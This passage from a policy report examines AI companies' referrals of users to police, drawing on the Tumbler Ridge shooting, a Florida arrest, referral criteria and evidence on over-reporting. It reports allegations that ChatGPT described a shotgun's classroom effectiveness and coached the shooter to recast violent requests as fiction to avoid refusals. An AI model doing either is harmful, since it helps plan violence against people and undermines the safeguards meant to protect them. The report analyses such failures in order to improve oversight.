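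Other signs appeared outside ChatGPT. She had used Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found a photograph on Reddit of her with a gun, and her mother had promoted her YouTube channel about hunting and firearms. Guns and hunting are ordinary interests in rural Canada. Roblox, Reddit and OpenAI also each saw only part of her activity.

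On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. According to the amended complaint, her last conversation with ChatGPT was titled "School Shooting Timing". NPR reported that she began the attack on the school less than three hours after the final message in that conversation.

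The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). O’Leary described the more flexible referral criteria in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months earlier and had already made the change when she wrote. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

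Details of the chats began to emerge in September. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026) recounts a report by Mother Jones, an American magazine, that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as allegedly saying "You can still be twisted", followed by "Just be clever about it". The Mother Jones journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

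The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). The December filings quote the conversations and support parts of the magazine's account, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, and OpenAI accuses them of being selective. A California judge has ordered the release of most of the chats, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted, so readers should be able to check the context.

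If the account is right, reviewers shouldn't dismiss a case just because the user calls the conversation fiction. They need to see the earlier messages to distinguish someone who asks a question directly, is refused and then asks for the same information in a story from someone who has been working on a novel for months.

### The Florida arrest

Anthropic acted much faster in the Florida case. The woman sent the messages on 26 and 27 September 2026, allegedly threatening a sheriff's office and mentioning a new gun. Deputies arrested her before the end of the month, at most four days after the first message. According to press accounts of the arrest report, an automated system flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company then contacted the authorities, the same order of events as at OpenAI.

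Neither her explanation that she used AI like a "diary" nor her arrest shows whether Anthropic made the right decision. Someone could confide a real plan to a diary, and the staff had to decide before anyone could ask her about it. The police needed only evidence of a threat to charge her, and the conversation was that evidence. Sheriff's deputies made the arrest, so some of the people who judged how serious the threat was may also have been its targets.

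### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for when a company may refer a private conversation. They draw mainly on three sets of American rules about breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules, the emergency exception for stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

| Criterion | Strength | What it asks |
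|---|---|---|
| Severity | Required | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? |
| Imminence | Presumptive | Is the harm about to happen? |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? |
| Judgement | Required | Does a person decide from facts in the conversation, and has the company published which facts matter? |
| Recipient | Recommended | Do only risks to others go to the police, and self-harm to crisis services? |
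| Minimum information | Required | Does the company say what it sends, and send only what is necessary? |
| Later use | Recommended, for governments | Does the law separately control the use of the chat to punish the user for writing it? |
| Notice | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Can users learn the criteria in advance, and does the company tell them about a referral once the danger has passed? |

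A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion is justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

The strength of each criterion depends partly on how many of the three sets of rules contain it. All three require serious harm, so severity is required, while only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive. Cheon and colleagues make imminence presumptive too, even though all three sets of rules require it in some form, to leave room for their exception for concrete preparations. The exception is sensible, but they acknowledge that it is their own proposal, and the existing rules don't support it.

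The required criteria are harder to accept if every referral must meet all of them. No company has published the facts that decide a referral, so by this standard none of the six could justify any referral today, even one that stopped a shooting. It makes more sense to treat advance publication as the company's duty and to judge each referral by the other required criteria. Anthropic can be at fault for keeping its criteria secret and still have been right to report the woman in Florida.

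The criterion on later use is directly relevant to her case. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a court should review a referred conversation before prosecutors use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. The court could ask whether the referral met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. Police could still use the chat as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. Court review would let a company act on a weaker suspicion without automatically exposing the user to a felony charge. The proposal deserves more attention from legislators than it has had.

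### What six companies disclose

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues examined how far company policies meet these criteria. They collected privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and documents about government requests. Three of the researchers separately judged the 27 documents, company by company. They excluded passages about answering police requests, alerting parents and reporting child abuse material, because they don't count these as referrals.

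| Company | Risks that may lead to a referral | Is imminence required? | Information it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Yes, in its safety notice | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and protecting its property | No, an emergency is only one ground | "Information", without further detail |
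| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or customers | No, an emergency is only one ground | "Limited information", including content |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not mentioned | Inputs, outputs, actions and other information |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | Not mentioned | Inputs and outputs |
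| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not mentioned | "Personal information" |

In its consumer terms, Anthropic also reserves the right to report a user to the police at its "sole discretion". Its policy on government requests mentions imminent death or physical harm, but the researchers interpreted that passage as covering emergency requests from the authorities. If the passage also covers referrals, Anthropic has named imminent danger as one ground for reporting a user, without limiting itself to that ground.

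OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others, but its privacy policy, updated in September, allows it to share personal data with governments for broader purposes, including protecting its own property. If the notice takes precedence, OpenAI has the narrowest criteria of the six companies. If the privacy policy does, no company has limited referrals to threats to life or to imminent danger, and Microsoft's promise to send only limited information also loses its force.

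The researchers initially gave priority to the broad provisions. After the first round, they gave priority to documents specifically about referrals instead, and judged seven of the 48 points again. They disclosed the change, and the new rule is a common way to interpret conflicting texts. But OpenAI's good result depends on a choice made after the researchers had seen how the documents conflicted. The findings about failures shared by all six companies are more reliable, because they hold under either rule. No company requires an identifiable target, says which facts decide a referral, or promises to tell the user afterwards.

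The documents show only what companies disclose, and a company with vague policies could still have careful staff. OpenAI could settle the conflict by adding one sentence to its privacy policy saying that the safety notice governs referrals, but the other companies would need to write more.

### Imminence in the two cases

Given what OpenAI says it knew in June 2025, a strict imminence criterion would have ruled out a referral. The attack was eight months away. As late as January 2026, the shooter asked a man about attacking her old school instead of a mall, according to the US criminal complaint that accuses him of helping her. OpenAI may therefore have been right that the danger was not imminent in June. If so, the fault lay in the criterion or in what the company did next.

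An imminence criterion works only if the company is still monitoring the user when the danger becomes imminent. The ban made that unlikely, because the user moved to an account that OpenAI didn't connect with her. If the lawsuit describes the later chats accurately, the final conversation would have met almost any definition of imminence. But no reviewer was reading it, and with under three hours left, a referral would have had to be very fast.

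A company that bans someone for violence but doesn't refer them to police should keep the case open. It could set a date for a second review and treat any suspected new account as urgent. It could also leave the account open for a few days with restricted answers while investigators decide, but it would then be serving and monitoring someone it already suspects. The user OpenAI banned was 17 at the time, so today the company might also alert a parent if their accounts were linked. OpenAI introduced parental controls only after it banned her.

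The Florida messages fit the criteria better, because the woman named a place and mentioned a gun. Cheon and colleagues don't mention a date in their summary of the case. If she gave none, a strict criterion might have blocked that referral too. Under their exception, much would depend on whether she connected the gun with the attack. Buying a gun is legal in Florida, and owning one is weak evidence of a plan unless the user says what it is for.

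OpenAI says its current criteria would lead it to refer the June 2025 Tumbler Ridge account to police, but it reached that conclusion knowing what the user went on to do. A fairer test would remove the identifying details from the file, mix it with 100 other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence that year, and give the set to reviewers who don't know the case. The new criteria would look precise if the reviewers referred that account and 3 others, but if they referred it and 60 others, OpenAI would know that catching it meant referring many other users too.

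### Preparation or prediction

The argument for relaxing the imminence requirement is that attackers often prepare for some time. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 attackers for the FBI. Among those whose planning time could be established, about three-quarters had planned for a week or longer. Someone who has bought a gun and visited a site may be dangerous without having chosen a day, and banning their account leaves them with the gun. Waiting for a date wastes the time when police could most easily step in.

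The opposing argument is that flexible criteria make referral depend on prediction. When a conversation mentions no date or target, the reviewer has to guess what kind of person the user is, and the record of professional tools suggests that people do this poorly even with much better information. Many of the people referred would have done nothing. Cheon and colleagues therefore want companies to respond to most worrying conversations with warnings, account restrictions and suggestions of counselling, and to refer only a narrow group of users to the police.

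These positions are closer than they look, because a reviewer who relies on preparation is still judging what the user might do, but from what the user has already done as well as from mood. OpenAI's published wording is much looser. OpenAI refers to a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" but doesn't specify what other facts can take the place of a missing target, weapon or date.

When there is no date or target, a workable exception could require the user to have stated their own intention to attack and described at least one step already taken towards it, such as getting a weapon for that purpose or visiting a site. Questions alone wouldn't count as steps, since novelists ask them too, but a series of increasingly practical questions after a stated intention should send the case to an investigator. A person would then have to judge whether the plan was realistic.

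By that rule, the Florida referral would be justified if the woman said the gun was for the attack. The June 2025 account is harder to judge because the reported scenarios may have been fantasies, and the public record doesn't show whether its user had stated an intention of her own. The rule would also miss some attackers who never describe their preparations. Other users would lie, or invent preparations to see how the chatbot reacts, and the police would visit some of them unnecessarily.

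Cheon and colleagues apply their criteria to four invented cases. In one, a user vents anger and writes "I want to kill them" but shows no means or preparation. The company should suggest counselling and not refer the user to the police. In another, a user plans to kill his family and then himself. The company should tell the police about the danger to his family if it meets the criteria, and direct him to crisis support for the suicide risk. In practice it can hardly separate the two risks, because the police need to know that the man they are about to visit is suicidal. It is better to tell them this and leave out the rest of what he has written about his mental health.

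### A checklist for one referral

Suppose a user writes that he has borrowed his brother's gun and will use it to kill his ex-wife at Thursday's custody hearing. Staff could work through the first four items below before calling the police. The other three make it possible to correct the decision afterwards.

| Item | What the company should do | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Facts relied on | Quote the lines that show the harm, target, timing, means and preparation, and any that point the other way | The threat, the hearing and the gun, with no sign of a script or quotation |
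| Human decision | Have two people read the conversation separately, and name the person who decides | Both reviewers favour a referral, and the manager on duty approves it |
| Recipient | Choose a police force that can reach the user or protect the target | Police near the court and near his home |
| Minimum data | Send the relevant exchanges, including the chatbot's replies, and enough to identify the user | His name, his contact details and four exchanges, but not his chats about debt |
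| Record | Keep the times, the criteria used, any disagreement and the outcome | The flag came at 9:10 and the call at 9:50, and staff will ask the police what happened |
| Appeal | Let the user contest both the ban and the referral | If the words came from a play, the company restores the account and tells the police |
| Later notice | Tell the user about the referral when it is safe, or record why not | After the hearing, once the police confirm that notice won't endanger her |

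Finding a second reader should not delay an urgent call. If the hearing began in ten minutes, one trained person could decide and a colleague could check the case right afterwards.

Sending the police as little as possible can also hurt the user. An excerpt with only the threatening lines may leave out the joke or story that explains them. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes a similar complaint. The minimum data should therefore include everything that might clear the user, even if that makes the file longer. The police can seek the rest through legal process.

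The record matters most when staff disagree. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the two sides dispute who was involved in the June 2025 decision and why the company didn't call the police. A manager who overrules a recommendation for or against referral should have to write down the reason. Companies should keep the same record when they decide against a referral, because any missed attacks will be among those cases.

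An appeal can limit the harm from a mistaken referral, though it can't undo a police visit. OpenAI lets users appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans but does not mention appeals against referrals. A company that finds it was wrong should send a correction to everyone who received the original report. Otherwise, the mistake may stay in police files long after the user's account is restored.

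Users can appeal only if they know about the referral, and someone the police quietly investigate and then stop investigating may never find out. Google and Meta already promise delayed notice for some emergency disclosures that governments request, so a similar promise for referrals should be feasible. Canadian privacy law goes further and requires prompt written notice after an emergency disclosure. A short delay is safer when the user is a suspected attacker, but the company should set a date to review the delay so that it doesn't become permanent.

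## What over-reporting does to users and police

A referral rule loose enough to catch most attackers will also give the police the names of many people who would never have hurt anyone. Over-reporting begins when weak referrals do more harm than good ones prevent. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet measure this for chatbots, but technology companies, banks, schools and therapists have reported suspicions for much longer, and researchers have studied the results.

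### Child abuse reports that police cannot rank

American platforms report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let platforms combine reports about the same viral image. NCMEC tries to locate each user so that it can send the report to the right police force.

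For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people who work with the tipline, including police, platform employees and NCMEC staff. Their summary of the paper, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, explains that the tipline leads to rescues and arrests, but that police struggle to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each contain one image and an internet address, yet one could lead to someone who forwarded a shocking meme and the other to someone who is abusing a child. If the platform hasn't said whether an employee looked at the image, the officer may need a warrant to open it.

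Some reports are false alarms, which drive police "nuts", as Grossman put it in Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*. One of the study's easier remedies is for platforms to label widely shared memes so that officers can set them aside. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several improvements within months of the study, and a new federal law made platforms keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days.

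Interviews can identify a problem but can't measure how many reports are useless, though Irish police figures give some idea. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed that about 20% contained abuse material. They classed about 11% as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. Most of the rest fell in between, so neither figure alone is the error rate.

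Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training its models. Amazon said it deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold. It gave no details of where the material came from, and NCMEC said it could not act on the reports, so police gained almost nothing from them.

A chatbot company can write a more useful report because it has the conversation and someone has read it. It should tell the police how serious it thinks the case is and why, rather than leaving them to guess from an excerpt.

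### Why fines can make reports less useful

Banks must report transactions they suspect involve laundered money, and can be fined if they don't. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) formally models what happens when the fines are too high. In the model, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious, so the government gets more reports but less information.

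A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a report costs the bank $100 in staff time, and that the bank pays a fine whenever it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. It will report a transaction if the probability of laundering times the fine is more than $100:

report when p > $100 ÷ fine

The bank has 10,000 transactions. It considers 100 of them highly suspicious, each with a 20% chance of being laundering. Another 900 each have a 2% chance, and the remaining 9,000 each have a 0.1% chance. Investigators have time for 100 cases and choose them at random because the reports all look alike.

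| Fine | Lowest probability worth reporting | Reports | Reports of real laundering | Cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 38 | About 4 |
| $200,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 47 | Fewer than 1 |

With the highest fine, more than twice as many launderers appear in the bank's reports, but investigators find almost none of them. The bank also has no reason to examine any transaction, because it reports them all. Takáts therefore suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to hold back weak ones.

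The damage in the example depends on the reports looking alike. If the bank passed on its estimate of p, investigators could start with the 100 most suspicious cases and find 20 launderers, whatever the size of the fine. Real reports contain some of this information, so the real loss is smaller, though probably still large. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, asked 19 large banks in 2018 how often law enforcement followed up on their reports, and the median was 4%. Banks would like to file fewer reports, and police can search the database without contacting the bank, so 4% is probably a low estimate of the share that are useful.

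Takáts found the American evidence consistent with the model, but evidence from Italy fits it less well. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on inspections and report quality to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

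The two findings are compatible because a fine for missed cases punishes a bank only for failing to report, while an inspector can also ask how the bank makes its decisions. A government that wants to put pressure on chatbot companies would do better to inspect a sample of the cases they referred and the cases they didn't than to fine them after an attack.

### Prevent and the boy whose school reported him three times

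Britain's Prevent programme is the closest large-scale comparison for reporting extremism. A 2015 law requires schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to help keep people from being drawn into terrorism, and anyone can refer a person they are worried about. Specialist police officers assess each case and send the more serious ones to a local panel called Channel, which can offer mentoring and other voluntary support. A referral doesn't create a criminal record (Home Office, *Prevent Programme Factsheet*, 2026).

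In the year to September 2025, Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, 39% more than a year earlier, and panels adopted 1,810 of them (18%), according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports that 56% of people in the adopted cases consented to support, so about one referral in ten led to support that the person accepted. Since 2015, about 5,700 people have accepted help out of more than 66,000 referrals, a similar share, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026).

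Most of the rise to 18%, from an average of 9% in earlier years, comes from a new way of counting. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) explains that officials now count a case when the panel adopts it, instead of waiting for the person to consent.

Many of the people in the other nine referrals in ten probably did need help of some kind. In the year to March 2025, police ended 6,999 cases before a panel saw them, but directed 62% of those people to other services. A commission reviewing the programme found that people make referrals to Prevent because there is "no other system in place" for young people with complex needs, according to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*.

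Sending a case through counter-terrorism police can be pointless. England's Children's Commissioner found in 2026 that 79% of referrals involving children ended without progressing through Prevent. Most of these referrals came from schools and colleges, and in at least 65% of those, the police sent the case back to an education setting.

The extra cases strain the system. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels are discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that two councils will treat similar people differently. The strain is partly due to funding choices. Merrick's *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* (2026) reported that the Home Office made this cut while underspending its own budget.

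Much of the recent rise followed the murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. The attacker was 17, and his school had referred him to Prevent three times. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes what happened each time.

In December 2019 the school reported that he had searched for American school shootings and admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times. Six days after a teacher raised the case, police arrested him for attacking a pupil at his previous school with a hockey stick, and he had a knife in his bag. One police assessment recommended involving a Channel panel, but officers visited him instead, found no extremist ideology and closed the case in January 2020. They did not record whether they had received his browsing history or the results of a search of his devices.

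The second referral, in early 2021, concerned social media posts about Colonel Gaddafi. Staff misspelled the boy's surname, and a supervisor could not find the first referral. A few months later the school reported his interest in the IRA and an internet search for London Bridge. Someone misspelled his name differently, but this time the officers realised he had been referred before. They noted that the school might be overreacting and closed the case again.

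The evidence doesn't support blaming overload for how Prevent handled the three referrals about the Southport attacker. Prevent received 4,915 referrals in the year to March 2021, fewer than half the current number. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) concluded that all three should have gone to a panel. The main failure it identified was that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed, which left him on a "merry-go-round of referrals". In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The inquiry found that if they had understood his history, they would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they could have learned about the ricin seeds he had bought.

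Southport therefore suggests that a referral achieves little unless somebody finds the earlier ones, finishes the enquiries and remains responsible for the person. It is much weaker evidence against making more referrals. A chatbot company could repeat the same mistake by sending the police one alarming conversation and considering the matter closed.

### Therapists and the fear of disclosure

Over-reporting can also do harm by changing what people are willing to say. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by 5%. American states adopted different laws at different times after the *Tarasoff* case, and Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law, accounting for fixed differences between states and for national trends.

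The proposed explanation is that patients with violent thoughts avoid therapy, or stay silent about those thoughts in it, if they know the therapist may have to report them. They then miss treatment that might have prevented violence. Therapists may also become reluctant to take on patients who seem dangerous.

The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Using survey data, the medical sociologist Jeffrey Swanson attributed about 4% of violence in the United States to serious mental illness. If homicide is similar, a 5% rise caused entirely by people in that group would mean they killed more than twice as often as before. The rise could be spread more widely, since many people in therapy have no serious mental illness, but a great many patients would still have to change their behaviour because of a law most of them had probably never heard of.

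Another problem is that many states adopted these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was driving up homicide much more in some places than in others. In a comparison across states, those differences can look like an effect of the law. Edwards also had no data on whether patients avoided treatment. His estimate is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it would be rash to use the 5% figure in a calculation about chatbots.

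### Do people search and confide less?

The evidence that surveillance changes what people read is stronger. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, fell by almost 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews found that after the revelations, people also made fewer Google searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

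Penney's figure could be too high. Two months before the revelations, bombs at the Boston Marathon had killed three people, which probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism. Some of the later fall in page views may have been interest returning to normal. Page views also don't show why anyone stayed away. But the two studies used different data, and their results point in the same direction. Almost everyone who reads about the Taliban is harmless, so most of the readers who stayed away must have been harmless too.

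Confiding in someone is different from looking something up, and Gale Lucas and colleagues studied a situation closer to a chatbot user's in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). They asked people to talk about themselves to a virtual interviewer on a screen. People who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing and showed their sadness more openly than those who believed a person was controlling it. Part of a chatbot's appeal is that nobody is listening, so learning that a reviewer might read the chat could make people guarded even if the police never see it.

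Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) played 562 adolescents a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would go back to such a doctor, compared with 62% when the doctor explained that there were exceptions and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality. The adolescents were answering about an imaginary doctor rather than making real decisions, but their answers suggest that a company has less to lose from explaining a narrow exception than from keeping quiet about it.

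Direct evidence about chatbots is thin. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and others in which users' acceptance of sharing chats with third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and removing names. A police referral has to identify the user, and few people read the terms they supposedly agreed to. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the online reaction after OpenAI disclosed its referrals in August 2025. A public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to work on their clients' cases. Angry posts are poor evidence of what people later type, though, and no published survey seems to have measured whether users confide less because of referrals.

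Such a survey would need to separate curious or unhappy people from people planning violence. The first group loses something by becoming guarded and nobody becomes safer, while if the second group becomes guarded, the company also loses its chance to notice them. How many people become guarded depends more on what people believe about referrals than on how many a company makes, so one widely reported arrest could have more effect than a hundred unpublicized ones.

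### What one false referral can do

Programs that scan what American pupils type on school accounts are probably the closest existing systems to chatbot monitoring. In *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025), the Associated Press described a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose classmates teased her about her tan. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday, and the school's software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. State law required the school to report threats of mass violence, so staff had little discretion to treat the message as just a bad joke.

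In Lawrence, Kansas, the same kind of software produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, and more than 200 were about homework. These alerts mostly stayed within the school, where an official could dismiss them with little harm.

A police visit can be dangerous if the person is in crisis. About a fifth of the people American police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 showed signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 after he developed delusions involving ChatGPT. His father, not an AI company, had called the police, but officers sent by a company would know even less about the person they were visiting. The legal scholar Mason Marks, whom Cheon and colleagues cite, warned in 2019 that software that detects suicide risk on social media can lead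 to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays.

Even an investigation that clears someone can expose much of their private data to police. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him and closed his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times the following year. Police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, location history, photographs and documents, and decided he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost his email, his phone number and years of family pictures.

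A chat history could be more revealing than any of that. A woman may be searched because of an angry message about her ex-husband, but she may also have told the chatbot about an affair, an abortion or her immigration status. The record can also last for years. Prevent keeps data on people it does not refer further, and officials normally review it for deletion only after six years.

People could also misuse referrals to harm others. Some already make hoax emergency calls to send armed police to an enemy's home, a practice known as swatting. In 2017 an officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a stranger in California invented a hostage situation at the address. Someone could do the same by opening a chatbot account in another person's name and describing an attack, or by typing threats on a shared computer. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI how it guards against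 this and got no reply. No such case involving a chatbot seems to be public, but a convincing fake would look like the conversations companies most want to report. Before a referral, staff should check whether the account is new and whether its name, payment details and usual location match. They should tell the police if any doubt remains.

### Attacks that tips have prevented

Despite these harms, the evidence on tips is a strong argument against reporting almost nobody. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the US Secret Service examined 67 averted plots against American schools. The plotters had often told other people what they intended, and fellow pupils were especially likely to notice and report it.

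Elyse Thulin and colleagues (2024) studied an anonymous tip line for schools in one southeastern state. Over four years it received about 18,000 tips, roughly a tenth of them involving firearms. The programme credits these tips with preventing six planned school attacks, or about one for every 3,000 tips and one for every 300 involving firearms.

Few people would want to close the tip line, even though those odds are terrible by the standards of the bank example. Most of the tips did not need the police. Staff could respond to a worried classmate's message by talking to the pupil, and the programme counted more than 1,000 mental health interventions. The low success rate is therefore easier to accept here than for police referrals.

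The count of six is uncertain because nobody can know which plans would have gone ahead, and the programme has an interest in appearing successful. The people sending the tips also know the pupil, an advantage over a detector that scans strangers' chats. But a user may tell a chatbot things he would never tell a classmate.

The evidence that Prevent is beneficial is weaker. The National Audit Office found signs that the programme helps people who receive support, but considered it inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. Of the cases adopted in the year to March 2025, 1,123 had since ended, and panels recorded no further radicalisation concerns in 85% of those. Some of those people might have lost interest anyway, and there is no comparison group from which to estimate how many.

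Failing to pass on a warning can do as much harm as a false alarm. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida. The government later agreed to pay the victims and their families $127.5 million. The caller did everything right, so Parkland is an argument for reporting threats and for fixing how those reports are handled. In Tumbler Ridge, police had no tip from OpenAI to act on.

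### A few hundred referrals a quarter

OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, too few to overwhelm the police. If each took ten hours of police time, about 800 a year would take 8,000 hours, or the full-time work of five officers, spread across several countries. If a legal duty increased the number of referrals a hundredfold, they would take 500 officers. The CyberTipline's problem of ranking millions of reports and the strain on Prevent's panels therefore matter mainly to legislators considering such a duty, as does Edwards's estimate, which concerns laws that applied to every therapist in a state.

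A wrongful report does the same harm to the person reported whether the company makes 200 referrals or 200,000. Fake accounts and reports that leave out what the police need are also risks at either scale. The Southport failures are relevant even to a small scheme, because they involved three referrals about one boy. The chilling effect depends partly on scale. A mass duty would probably frighten more people, but users can't easily tell how rare referrals are, and the arrests they read about are much the same under either arrangement.

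Takáts's model is harder to apply here because no law in the United States or Canada fines a company for failing to report a violent user. But lawsuits and bad publicity can create similar pressure. OpenAI relaxed its referral criteria before any court or parliament required it to, and every company can see the damage Tumbler Ridge has done to it. Prevent's legal duty was already nine years old at the time of the Southport attack, and publicity alone seems to have driven much of the rise in referrals that followed. Referrals under a voluntary scheme could rise in the same way after the next attack, so companies and police should agree on what a referral must contain and who will follow it up now, while there are still few enough for someone to read each one properly.

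## Publishing figures that outsiders can check

OpenAI gave its count of police referrals in one sentence of a blog post. To judge whether the company refers too many users or too few, an outsider would also need to know how many conversations its staff read, what the police found and how often the company later decided it had been wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar figures on other subjects, such as child abuse material and banned accounts.

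### What companies publish now

OpenAI regularly publishes counts of government requests for user data. According to its *Trust & transparency*, in the first half of 2026 it received 620 requests for account details such as names and payment records, 146 for content such as chats, and 28 emergency requests. In the first half of 2024, the corresponding figures were 29, 8 and 0. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. The figures cover only requests from the authorities, so they leave out referrals that OpenAI makes to the authorities on its own initiative.

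OpenAI also counts its CyberTipline reports of child abuse material. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The number of reports can exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and it sends supplementary reports in the worst cases. More users and better scanning would both produce more reports, so the rise of about 130-fold doesn't mean that abuse on ChatGPT grew by the same amount.

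Anthropic publishes more about its bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 10.6% of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed. The higher success rate could mean that the company made more mistakes, or that it became more willing to admit them.

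The appeals don't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, the error rate was about 0.4%. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The total also includes bans for using Claude from unsupported countries or breaking commercial terms, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans concerned violence.

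Anthropic's child safety figures are more informative because they separate detection methods. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned other abuse such as grooming. Adding these up shows that 254 reports are missing from the breakdown. However, the company previously counted pieces of content instead of reports, so outsiders cannot calculate how much reporting grew.

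Anthropic also publishes counts of the government requests it receives. In the second half of 2025, it received 2 requests for content, 20 for other data, 7 to preserve data, and no emergency requests. It does not publish a count of its referrals to police, though the Florida case shows that it makes them.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't appear to publish a count of police referrals from chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot either. Their most detailed moderation figures cover other services, for which EU law requires regular reports. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large search and platform services. Meta reports on Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft on LinkedIn, and X, which has the same owner as xAI, on its social network.

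### What 200 referrals cannot show

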